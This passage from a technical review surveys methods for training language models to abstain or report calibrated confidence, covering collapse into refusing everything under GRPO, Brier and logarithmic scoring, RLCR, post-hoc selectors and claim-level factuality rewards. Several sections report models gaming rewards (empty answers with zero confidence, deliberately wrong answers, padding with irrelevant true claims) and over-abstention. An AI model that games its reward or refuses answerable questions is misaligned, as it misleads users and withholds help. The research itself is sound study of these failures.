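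- The size of the gradient, which is the combined push that the rewards give the model's parameters. At the end of the collapsed 1.5B runs it was exactly 0, compared with 108 in the control.
- Accuracy when the model is forced to answer, which shows whether it has lost the knowledge or only stopped using it.

The gradient can be zero even when the model hasn't collapsed into refusing everything. If a model answered every easy question correctly and declined every hard one, all the replies in each group would earn the same reward, and the gradient would also be zero. Measuring how often the model answers questions it knows the answer to distinguishes the two cases, and it is the easiest of these measurements to add.

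Before training, developers can check whether the model is at risk of learning to refuse everything by sampling its answers to the training questions and comparing their average accuracy with L/(1 + L).

### Why TruthRL did not collapse

TruthRL also uses GRPO, yet its model still answered 76% of CRAG's questions. Che and colleagues see no contradiction, because TruthRL's penalty is 1 and erasing it therefore changes nothing. They also suggest that answering everything probably didn't lose points on TruthRL's training questions.

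The published results support this. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got slightly more of CRAG's test questions right than wrong, so its average score would have been slightly above zero with an error penalty of 1. With a penalty of 4.5, even the version trained only for accuracy would have averaged −1.17, so the same method might have failed.

Pan and colleagues also found no runaway refusal when they trained the same model with TruthRL's reward on 656 CRAG questions. The model still averaged 67% accuracy on the AbstentionBench questions that have reference answers. They trained it for only 20 steps, but the 1.5B model collapsed in ten steps, so the short run probably doesn't fully explain why this model kept answering.

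The theory has more trouble explaining a result from Gao and colleagues, who trained Llama on Natural Questions with an error penalty of 1. The original model got more questions wrong than right, so answering everything did lose points. They call the model's early drift toward declining to answer an irreversible "abstention trap". But the trained model still answered 46% of the questions and got three-quarters of those right, so it abstained too often but did not refuse everything.

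The logic puzzles are another partial exception, because the small Qwen model learned to decline mostly the hard ones. Its original error rate was about 15%, so at a penalty of 10 it would have lost an average of at least 0.65 points per puzzle by answering them all. Losing points on average is therefore necessary for this kind of collapse but not sufficient. These models may have had better signals for telling questions apart than the single limited signal assumed in the proof.

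### Tests by other researchers

Che and colleagues acknowledge that they used language models from only one family, Qwen2.5, chose the training questions to meet the loss condition, and forced the first word, which is unlike normal use. They did not test refusals in the model's own words.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and let it write its reasoning before giving a number or "I don't know". The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so answering everything breaks even at an error penalty of 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps with penalties above and below that value.

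| Penalty | Break-even confidence | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (two runs) | 0.37 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 (one run) | 0.65 | 3% |
| 2.93 (one run) | 0.75 | 6% |
| 9.38 (two runs) | 0.90 | 99% or more |

At the highest penalty, the model declined to answer even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. The same kind of collapse happened here without a forced first word, although this model is also from the Qwen2.5 family.

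The run with a penalty of 2.93 is more surprising because answering everything lost points at the start. Bottman and Oblomkov argue that the outcome depends on whether practice makes the answers accurate enough before abstentions replace them. Within 40 steps, the model's accuracy on the problems it answered had passed the required 75%, and from then on answering gained points on average. At the highest penalty, accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, well short of the required 90%, before the model stopped answering.

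They tested the race more directly on logic problems, where the model could make one claim for a small guaranteed reward or try for a larger one that required a valid demonstration. In some runs, a program checked the demonstration. In matched runs, the larger reward was given at random, with the same average reward at the start, so better demonstrations earned nothing extra. Of nine pairs that began below break-even, five checked runs recovered, while all nine random runs settled on the guaranteed reward. The race would also explain why Mohamadi and colleagues saw over-abstention fade at one penalty but become permanent at a harsher one.

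Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found the same collapse in newer Qwen models and in non-language tasks. They gave 1 point for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback, which makes c the break-even confidence. With c at 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B learned to abstain on every competition math problem in its training set. With c at 0.5, a 4B model playing Minesweeper always took the safe option and never finished a board. A small network in a maze collapsed under both GRPO and RLOO at 0.4, and under RLOO at every value from 0.3 up. At 0.1 it almost never used the fallback, so only a narrow range of values for c was useful. Bonuses for varied behavior did not help, as the theory predicts.

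### Keeping the model answering

One way to keep the model from refusing everything is to add easier questions. If the model were right on 25% of hard questions and 95% of easy ones, with a penalty of 4.5 for each wrong answer, answering everything would lose points unless more than 81% of the training questions were easy. That would leave far fewer hard questions from which the model could learn when to abstain.

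Starting with a lower penalty is more practical. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend rewarding attempts generously until the model's success rate exceeds the stricter threshold, then tightening the rewards. On their harder logic problems, a model trained this way still made the honest attempt on at least 67% of problems in all three runs. Models trained under the stricter reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% before recovering to between 20% and 47%. Bottman and Oblomkov did not try this schedule with "I don't know" answers, but the same reasoning applies.

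Arora and colleagues change the training objective instead, and maximize

(1 − c) × log P(correct) + c × log P(not wrong)

The slope of log P, where P is the probability of a correct answer, is the slope of P divided by P. The slope of P contains a factor that shrinks as correct answers become rare. Dividing by P cancels that factor, so training still pushes the model toward answering. On the math problems where ordinary training led to total abstention, the 1.7B model reached 21% correct and 58% abstentions. A 4B model trained to respond to different levels of caution made errors on 8.9% of problems from AIME, a math competition, at its most cautious setting and 79.1% at its boldest, while its success rate differed by only 3.1 points.

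If every sampled reply to a question is an abstention, the new objective gives them all the same weight and the model learns nothing from that question. The objective can therefore do little for a model that has already stopped answering, so developers need to use it from the start.

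## Training the answer and the decision to give it separately

Che and colleagues keep a model from learning to refuse everything by having it answer every question during training and attach a confidence report, the estimated probability that the answer is right. Once the model is in use, a program withholds any answer whose reported confidence falls below a threshold. Other researchers train the model only for accuracy and then build a separate tool to judge its answers. With either method, the developer can set the error penalty after training and change it without retraining.

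### Rewarding an honest number

For a confidence report to be useful, honest reports have to earn more than exaggerated ones. The usual tool is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950. It is the squared gap between the reported confidence c and the outcome Y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (c − Y)²

Lower is better. If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected score is

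q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (c − q)² + q(1 − q)

The model's report affects only the term (c − q)², which is zero when c = q, so it does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

If an answer is right 70% of the time, reporting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for claiming certainty. Squaring the difference between c and Y is essential. If the penalty were the absolute difference, the average would be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

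### Why the Brier score alone rewards wrong answers

The other term, q(1 − q), penalizes even a model that reports its confidence honestly. It is largest when q, the chance that the answer is right, is 0.5, and falls to zero when q is 0 or 1. A model with a 30% chance of naming the right birthday receives an average penalty of 0.21, but if it gives an absurd date and reports zero confidence, it receives none. On hard questions, where the chance of being right is below 50%, an honest model can therefore reduce its penalty by making its answer slightly worse.

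Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) saw this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they took a 7B Qwen model already trained for accuracy and continued training it on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earned a perfect Brier score.

Their own method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a correct answer:

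reward = Y − (c − Y)²

An honest model's expected reward is now q − q(1 − q) = q². This increases as q goes from 0 to 1, so a better answer always has a higher expected reward.

Che and colleagues argue that the bonus for a correct answer should be more than 1 point, and they used 2. With a bonus of 1, a model that always reports zero confidence gains 1 point for a correct answer but loses 1 for the inaccurate confidence report. It scores 0, the same as for a wrong answer, so the score does not favor correct answers until the model's reported confidence changes. The table shows the expected score under each version for a model that reports its confidence honestly.

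| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | With a bonus of 1 | With a bonus of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

A fixed bonus for correct answers does not fix every proper scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln c for a correct answer given with confidence c and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, so it has no upper limit. With a bonus of 1, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right scores higher on average by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

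Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next one. Trained with the logarithmic score, the model learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the model trained with the Brier score kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. But on real questions, the logarithmic version kept giving valid answers and was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version, so whether this failure occurs depends on the data.

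### What RLCR achieved

For their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of those paragraphs from each question, so the model often lacked information it needed. The model reasoned, answered, analyzed what might be wrong and then stated its confidence.

The table uses two measures of how well confidence tracks correctness. The ranking score (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The last three columns show averages over six other datasets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

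| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Ranking | Calibration error | Other accuracy | Ranking | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy only, with a second model as judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Reward of 0.5 for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 54% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

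For abstention, the ranking score matters more than the calibration error. A model that reported 62% confidence for every HotpotQA answer would have almost no calibration error, but those reports would not help decide which answers to withhold. Its Brier score would be about 0.24. RLCR scored 0.21 and accuracy-only training scored 0.37, so most of the improvement came from reducing overconfidence and only a little from telling right answers from wrong ones.

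The comparison with abstention training is a little unfair, because that model was never trained to state a number and the test prompt told it not to abstain. The comparison with the separate judge is more informative. When Damani and colleagues trained on math instead, the judge ranked math answers better than RLCR did, 0.78 to 0.67, but did worse on other subjects. A model that judges its own answers seems to transfer better to new kinds of questions.

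The written analysis helps, but most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09 and its replies were less than half as long. Asking the accuracy-only model to write the same analysis barely reduced its error, which was still 0.34. Reinforcement learning may not be necessary, since *ConfTuner* describes a version of the Brier score for ordinary fine-tuning that needs no target confidence scores.

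### One report for every error penalty

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same reward from the break-even rule. They first tried to train an adjustable model directly, by putting a random threshold t in each prompt and penalizing an error by t/(1 − t). The model's abstention rate hardly responded to the threshold, and it declined too many questions even when errors carried no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues had similar trouble with randomly drawn penalties.

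So they had the model report a confidence p instead, and worked out what that report would earn if a program used it at every possible threshold:

1. Score a correct answer +1, an error −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, which makes t the break-even confidence.
2. Give the answer when p is at least t, and abstain otherwise.
3. Average the result over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

The program answers at a share p of the thresholds, and these answers contribute +p if the answer is right and −p if it is wrong. The abstentions at the remaining thresholds contribute p − p² in total. The reward is therefore 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for an error, which is exactly the RLCR reward. Training on it amounts to training for every error penalty at once, with equal weight on each threshold. A developer who cares mostly about very low or very high thresholds can weight those more heavily, which leads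 to a logarithmic reward.

After training on math problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a ranking score of 0.90 on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, compared with 0.79 after accuracy-only training. It also solved slightly more of the problems (39.5% against 36.1%). The paper's headline result is that this small model gains more from abstaining than GPT-5 does. That gain is relative to each model's own performance, and GPT-5 solved 68% of the problems without abstaining at all, so the result doesn't mean the small model is safer to ask.

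Wu and colleagues also tested the model on SimpleQA without training it on factual questions. Its ranking score rose from 0.56 to 0.70, which suggests that some of what it learned about judging its own answers carries over from math to facts. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. They call this comparable to Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only Gemini's error was close, at 0.45, while Grok's was much lower, at 0.31. The model got only 5.8% of the questions right, so an error of 0.46 means that it was still very overconfident. The order of its confidence scores transferred much better than their values, so a threshold chosen on math problems would let through far too many false answers.

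PPO also provides a confidence estimate as a by-product, because it trains a second network to predict the reward. On BeyondAIME, this network's predictions had a lower calibration error than the model's stated confidence (0.06 against 0.18), but on SimpleQA their error was higher (0.67 against 0.46).

### Replacing the refusal with a report

Che and colleagues explain why confidence reporting should keep working under the conditions that make an abstaining model collapse. If a model reports confidence c and its chance of being right is q, the push on c is 2(q − c). This expression lacks the factor that shrinks as an abstaining model stops answering. A model that reports 0 when its chance of being right is 0.3 therefore gets an upward push of 0.6, however long it has been reporting 0.

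In the simulation where the abstaining model answered no questions, the ideal was to answer 47% of them. A model trained to report its confidence answered 44% and earned 97% of the best possible score.

They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the question mix that had made it refuse everything. Over three runs, coverage rose from 0.47 to about 0.8, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69 and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. This is clearly better than answering nothing, but a model that was right 69% of the time and reported 69% confidence for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.21. If the published figures cover the same questions, the small model's reported confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. A single run at 7B did much better, with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.05.

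A simple classifier, called a linear probe, read these models' confidence from their internal state after the question, rather than from anything they wrote. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the repair with confidence stated in words.

### What reported confidence tracks

That gap matters because a model's stated confidence may reflect something other than its chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models a question and then how confident they were. In a separate step, each model was given its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The models reported their confidence before the prompts mentioned this choice.

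The models' reports predicted the later decision better than they predicted correctness. The difference in ranking score averaged 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and format. The probabilities the models assigned to their answers showed no reliable difference of this kind.

The difference alone proves little, because if a model abstains whenever its confidence is low, its confidence will predict the decision well even if it is only a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the confidence reports that the answer probabilities could account for. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, what remained still predicted the decision, with a median ranking score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. This is good evidence that the reports contain something unrelated to correctness, provided that the answer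 probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether its answer is correct. They may not in models that reason first, where the reports predicted correctness better than the probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

Measurements of the internal activations of one of the models, Gemma 4, support the same conclusion. Right after the model answered, a linear probe predicted its later decision with a ranking score of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with a score of only 0.66.

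Kumaran's experiments didn't use RLCR, which trains a model's confidence reports against the answer key, so they don't show that reports trained this way have the same flaw. They show that a developer can't verify a report by checking whether the model acts on it, because a model can consistently act on high confidence in false answers.

### Training for accuracy, then selecting

Zhang and colleagues, who argued for comparing methods at matched coverage, leave the confidence estimate out of the reinforcement learning altogether. Their method, Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS), has two stages. The model first trains with GRPO for accuracy alone. A separate estimator then scores each answer, and a program withholds those that score below a threshold. They tried four estimators:

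- the average probability of the words in the answer
- the model's own judgment of whether its answer is true
- semantic entropy, which samples ten more answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree
- a linear probe, fitted to the trained model's internal state on questions with known answers.

The idea came from asking why abstention training works. At a given coverage, a method can have a lower error rate than another because it gives better answers or because it withholds the right ones. Let r₀ be the starting model's error rate and let k be coverage. Then

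risk = r₀/k − A − D × (1 − k)/k

where A is answering ability, the number of wrong answers the method corrects minus the number of right ones it spoils, divided by the number of answers given. D is distinguishing ability, the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong.

Suppose the starting model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and two methods each answer 70 of them. The first doesn't change any answers and withholds 30, of which 24 were wrong. That leaves 16 errors, a risk of 22.9%. The second also withholds 24 wrong answers and 6 right ones, but its training has corrected 7 wrong answers and made 2 right ones wrong. It makes 11 errors, a risk of 15.7%. Both methods are equally good at deciding when to abstain (D is 0.8 for both), so the difference in risk comes entirely from A.

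Zhang and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they compared TruthRL with selection applied to the untrained model. They used three models and three sets of factual questions, and matched every selector's coverage to TruthRL's.

| Method | Withheld questions that the starting model got wrong | Net answers corrected, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by word probability | 59.5% | 0 |
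| Selection by the model's own judgment | 74.8% | 0 |
| Selection by semantic entropy | 84.6% | 0 |
| TruthRL | 84.3% | 5.1% |

These percentages overstate the skill involved in choosing which answers to withhold. On PopQA, the untrained Qwen2.5 model got about 80% of the questions wrong, so withholding answers at random would also have given a figure of about 80%.

Wei and colleagues interpret TruthRL's results as a sign that training makes the model better at recognizing the limits of its knowledge. The table partly supports this interpretation. TruthRL chose which questions to decline far better than word probabilities would have, but only about as well as a method that needs ten extra answers per question. This improvement is therefore not a reason to prefer TruthRL when a good estimator is available.

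The remaining advantage was in answering, which ordinary accuracy training also improves. When it answered the same share of questions as TruthRL, TAPS with the linear probe had a mean risk 1.5 points lower. Its risk was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons, which tested nine model-dataset pairs with three abstention rewards for TruthRL. The results differed greatly between models.

| Model | TruthRL, mean risk | TAPS, mean risk | Comparisons TAPS won |
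|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.0% | 28.7% | 4 of 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.8% | 23.8% | 9 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 25.5% | 25.4% | 4 of 9 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from Qwen3-8B, the only one of the three models built to reason at length. The 27 comparisons also aren't independent, because they compare the same TAPS model with three versions of TruthRL with similar coverage. Overall, TAPS did about as well as TruthRL on two models and clearly better on the third. This pattern would matter more than the average gain if it held for other reasoning models, but one model isn't enough to tell.

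R-Tuning did worse, with a mean risk of 29.0% at its own coverage, compared with 20.9% for TAPS and 23.6% for semantic entropy applied to the untrained model.

Accuracy training can damage the signals that a selector uses. On Llama, the estimators that didn't learn from examples of correct and incorrect answers often became much worse at ranking answers after accuracy training. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it to the trained model. A developer who reuses an old estimator after further training could lose much of its benefit.

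### A learned selector on a small budget

Terven and colleagues compared similar options on Qwen3-14B. Their selector was a copy of the model with a small set of added parameters, trained on 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions to predict whether an answer is correct. The baseline was the model's own true-or-false judgment without this training. They adjusted both on another 500 questions so the scores matched actual accuracy, and tested them at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85.

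Averaged over the two thresholds, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9%, while risk fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The results for the separate thresholds are more informative. The last column gives the average score per question under their payoffs, where an abstention scores 0.

| Test and threshold | Coverage, baseline → selector | Risk, baseline → selector | Score, baseline → selector |
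|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% → about 41% | 23.0% → 16.2% | 0.048 → 0.077 |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% → 20.9% | 0% → 11.3% | 0.000 → 0.008 |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2% → 14.7% | 63.2% → 45.7% | −0.060 → −0.016 |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% → 4.3% | 100% → 33.8% | −0.002 → −0.008 |

At the 0.65 threshold, the two methods answered almost the same share of TriviaQA questions, but the selector made about 30% fewer errors. This is the clearest evidence that the selector was better at choosing which answers to release. The rise in coverage comes almost entirely from the 0.85 threshold, where the baseline released only two answers out of 2,000.

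The selector hadn't trained on NQ-Open, and it scored lower there than a program that always abstains. Correcting the grading mistakes that Terven and colleagues found in a sample still left its score slightly negative. The selector did rank NQ-Open answers better than the baseline did (0.79 against 0.65), so much of the problem was probably that its scores were too high. At a threshold of 0.65, it should have been right at least 65% of the time, but it was right only 54%. Adjusting the scores using a few hundred NQ-Open questions might have fixed this, but Terven and colleagues deliberately kept the TriviaQA settings to test transfer.

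Twelve models were also trained with reinforcement learning to answer or abstain directly. The runs tested larger groups of replies, training on each question at several thresholds, and a penalty that changed with the threshold in the prompt. Each change raised the average score on TriviaQA, but results varied so much between runs that every 99% confidence interval included zero. The best variant averaged 0.009 per question, compared with 0.042 for the selector.

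These results suggest that a developer with little computing power should try a selector first, since training all three copies of it took less than two hours in total. They don't show that selectors beat reinforcement learning, because each reinforcement learning run used only 504 questions, a quarter as many as the selector, and lasted about two hours.

### An extra step or a built-in decision

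The main advantage of deciding outside the model whether to answer is control over coverage. With TAPS, moving the threshold can set coverage to any level. TruthRL needs a new training run for each level of caution, and varying its abstention reward from −0.5 to +0.5 moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of the nine settings that Zhang and colleagues tested. The setup may partly explain this small effect, because the same change moved coverage by about 18 points in Wei and colleagues' own experiment on CRAG, where the model had documents to read.

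Deciding separately whether to give an answer adds a step to every reply. Semantic entropy multiplies the computation for a reply by roughly ten. A linear probe adds almost no computation when the model answers, but it needs graded answers for training and access to the model's internal state. A selector like Terven's has to process each question and answer again. A model that has learned to abstain needs no separate step, and it keeps abstaining when somebody copies it into another product, whereas an accuracy-trained model without its selector answers almost everything.

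The two approaches can also be combined. When Zhang and colleagues added a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, the combination sometimes had lower risk than TAPS at low coverage. But the probe could only withhold more answers, because the TruthRL model gives no answer to recover when it declines. A developer who always wants a cautious system might accept that limit.

A trained confidence report is a compromise, because one model produces both the answer and an adjustable number. Zhang and colleagues mention such reports as a possible estimator for TAPS but didn't test one, so we don't know whether choosing answers by RLCR's numbers would work as well as using a probe.

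None of these experiments gave the model credit for falling back on a vaguer answer. A selector with low confidence in "Honolulu" withholds it, even if the model's confidence in the country is high. Goren and colleagues' method, which chooses among increasingly vague versions of an answer, would avoid this. A confidence report trained with the Brier score could replace the untrained confidence that their method uses.

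## Training for long answers made of many claims

A biography can contain dozens of claims, and a model usually knows some of them but not others. Refusing to write the biography would withhold the claims it knows, so in long answers abstaining mostly means leaving out or flagging doubtful claims. A developer therefore needs a way to judge each claim separately and a reward that doesn't favor writing one safe sentence and stopping.

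### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most researchers follow a procedure set by two automatic measures, FActScore (2023) and VeriScore (2024):

1. A language model splits the reply into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
2. A search finds documents about each claim, in Wikipedia for FActScore and through Google for VeriScore.
3. A language model reads the documents and labels each claim supported or unsupported.
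4. The number of supported claims divided by the total gives the reply's precision.

Goren and colleagues give the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897", which contains claims about nationality, profession and date of birth. If only the day is wrong, a program that treats the date as one claim finds one error in three claims, while a program that separates the day from the year finds one in four. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) describes splitting text into claims like this as ambiguous and highly sensitive to modeling choices.

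Checking is also slow. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per reply, far too long for reinforcement learning, which needs thousands of scores. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* describes a version that runs the steps in parallel and takes under five seconds.

### How the reward treats doubtful claims

Suppose a model could include ten claims about a person that are each 98% likely to be true, and five more that are each 70% likely. The table shows the expected reward for three possible replies, assuming that errors are independent.

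| Reward | One sure claim | Ten sure claims | All fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are true | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 1 if every claim is true, otherwise 0 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| +1 per true claim, −1 per false claim | 0.96 | 9.6 | 11.6 |
| +1 per true claim, −3 per false claim | 0.92 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

Rewarding the share of true claims gives the model no reason to write ten claims it is sure of instead of one. In practice, some claims are more likely to be true than others, so the model gets the highest expected share by stating only the surest one. The all-or-nothing reward discourages detail even more, because each added claim multiplies the chance that the whole answer is true by that claim's own probability of being true.

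Scoring each claim separately avoids this, as it does for lists. At a penalty of 1, each doubtful claim adds 0.4 points on average, so the model should keep all five. At a penalty of 3, each one loses 0.2 points on average, so the model should drop them.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a reward of this kind. Each claim scores 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, minus a fixed penalty ε, so adding a claim raises the expected reward when its probability of being true exceeds ε. Without this penalty, a model could raise its expected reward by adding claims that were unlikely to be true. The reply must also pass checks on relevance and format, or it scores −1. Without the relevance check, any true statement would be rewarded, however trivial.

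Even with a well-designed total reward, GRPO normally gives every word in a reply the same advantage. If one false claim makes a reply score below its group's average, training also discourages the true claims around it. *FARCA* (2026) proposes applying the result of each check to the part of the reply it covers, and giving less weight to unreliable checks.

### Early methods based on preferences

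The first widely used methods avoided slow checks during training by collecting preferences in advance. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues introduced FactTune. They fine-tuned a model on texts such as biographies, sampled replies from it, scored them with FActScore and used DPO to favor the more accurate ones. FLAME took a similar approach in 2024. These methods helped establish that a model should learn from its own replies instead of from reference texts full of facts it doesn't know. But accurate replies tend to be shorter, so DPO can teach the model to write short ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* limits this in its own DPO baseline by pairing only replies whose lengths differ by at most about 10%. That baseline raised the precision of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 45.0% to 67.8%, but a judge preferred its replies to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

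### An all-or-nothing reward that kept the detail

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use an all-or-nothing reward, which they call binary retrieval-augmented reward (binary RAR), despite its bias toward short replies. Before training, they collect up to ten web pages for each question. During training, a search program picks the eight passages most relevant to the model's reply, and a larger model checks whether the reply contradicts them. The reply earns 0 if there is any contradiction and 1 otherwise. Training is two to four times faster than with VeriScore because binary RAR doesn't split the reply into claims.

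The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B. WildHallucination requires long answers about a range of subjects, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge general helpfulness.

| Training | False claims, biographies | False claims, WildHallucination | Wrong answers, PopQA | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 71.2% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9% | 39.8% | 65.2% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with VeriScore | 51.7% | 29.5% | 43.6% | 42.2 |
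| Reinforcement learning with binary RAR | 45.8% | 29.2% | 26.8% | 53.9 |

Binary RAR cut the average hallucination rate on the two long-answer tests from 61.9% to 37.5%, a relative reduction of 39.3%. The paper's abstract also reports 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative reduction is 62%.

Training made the biographies much shorter but removed little correct information. The average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so about 16 of the claims removed were false. Replies on AlpacaEval also became shorter, and the judge preferred them about as often as before.

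After training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of the questions on PopQA. It answered 18.0% of all the questions correctly, down from about 20.4%, and avoided about 18 errors for each correct answer it lost.

These results are better than we would expect from the reward alone. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer, and the break-even confidence is 100%. A model that maximized only this reward would decline every question it wasn't certain about and write almost empty biographies.

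Chen and colleagues rely on the KL penalty to prevent this. When they set its strength to 0.001 in one experiment, the model earned high rewards with short, uninformative replies. At 0.003, its replies stayed detailed. But they used 0.001 for the 8B model in their main results, so the safe value may differ between models or training runs.

They also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. This is sensible, but it is part of why the loss in helpfulness was small. The VeriScore model's AlpacaEval score fell by 23%, so they apparently didn't apply the same limit to that model. Part of binary RAR's advantage may come from this difference.

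Chen and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing reward is harder to exploit because it gives no partial credit. They tested three alternatives:

- Turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward, with a cut-off at 0.5, still left it sensitive to writing style and made the replies less useful.
- Rewarding the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict led the model to add true but less relevant statements.
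- Having the same checking model rate factuality from 0 to 10 led the model to write in styles that it favored.

Binary RAR penalizes only contradictions, so a reply that invents a detail about an obscure person can still earn full reward if none of the stored pages mention that detail. An all-or-nothing reward also gives little guidance when errors are common. If a reply has fifteen claims that are each 70% likely to be true, a group of eight replies has only about a 4% chance of including one with no errors. In most groups, every reply would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them.

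### Why answers shrink

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also rewards long answers only if every claim is supported, but doesn't use a KL penalty. For short questions, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer.

The table shows how Qwen3-4B's long answers changed. The numbers of true and false claims are calculated from the published claim counts and the share of claims that were correct. FACTS Grounding gives the model a document to answer from, while in the other two tests the model answers from memory.

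| Test | Claims per reply | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| FActScore biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

Training clearly helped on biographies, where most of the original claims were false. On LongFact, about 90% of the claims were already correct, and the model lost about three true claims for each false one it avoided. That trade is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than about three times as much harm as a true one does good. A developer should check how accurate a model's long answers already are before training it this way.

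The share of biographies counted as fully correct rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but this exaggerates the improvement. The trained model refused about 30% of the questions, and refusals count as correct because they contain no false claims. At most about 14% of the questions received a biography without errors.

Wang and colleagues noticed the shrinking and tried three ways to stop it. Their main version subtracts up to 0.2 from the reward for a reply with little information. In the fifteen-claim example, the reward for a one-claim reply would then be 0.98 − 0.2 = 0.78. If the judge gave the ten-claim reply half the penalty, its reward would be 0.82 − 0.1 = 0.72, so training should still favor the one-claim reply.

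They also tried adding a reward when a judge rated the new reply more informative than the original model's. This did not meaningfully increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge penalized the original replies for their many false statements. Directly rewarding the number of claims lengthened replies but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests, which is unsurprising because a false claim raises the count as much as a true one.

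Replacing the all-or-nothing reward with the share of supported claims slightly improved the accuracy of individual claims and helped whole replies even less. This is a reason to doubt that binary rewards are always better, even though the results from Chen and colleagues might suggest they are. How a developer controls length and drift from the starting model may matter as much as the choice of reward.

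Their model also learned to refuse only when told that it could. They included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half the training prompts. When they removed it from all the test prompts, the model failed to recognize any of the unanswerable questions. They recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

### Rewarding detail and relevance

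Rewarding the number of true claims can make answers longer, but it also rewards true claims that don't address the question. An early model trained for *Learning to Reason for Factuality* was asked who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The method's reward for a reply with F supported claims out of T is

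F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the reply to a reference reply, otherwise 0)

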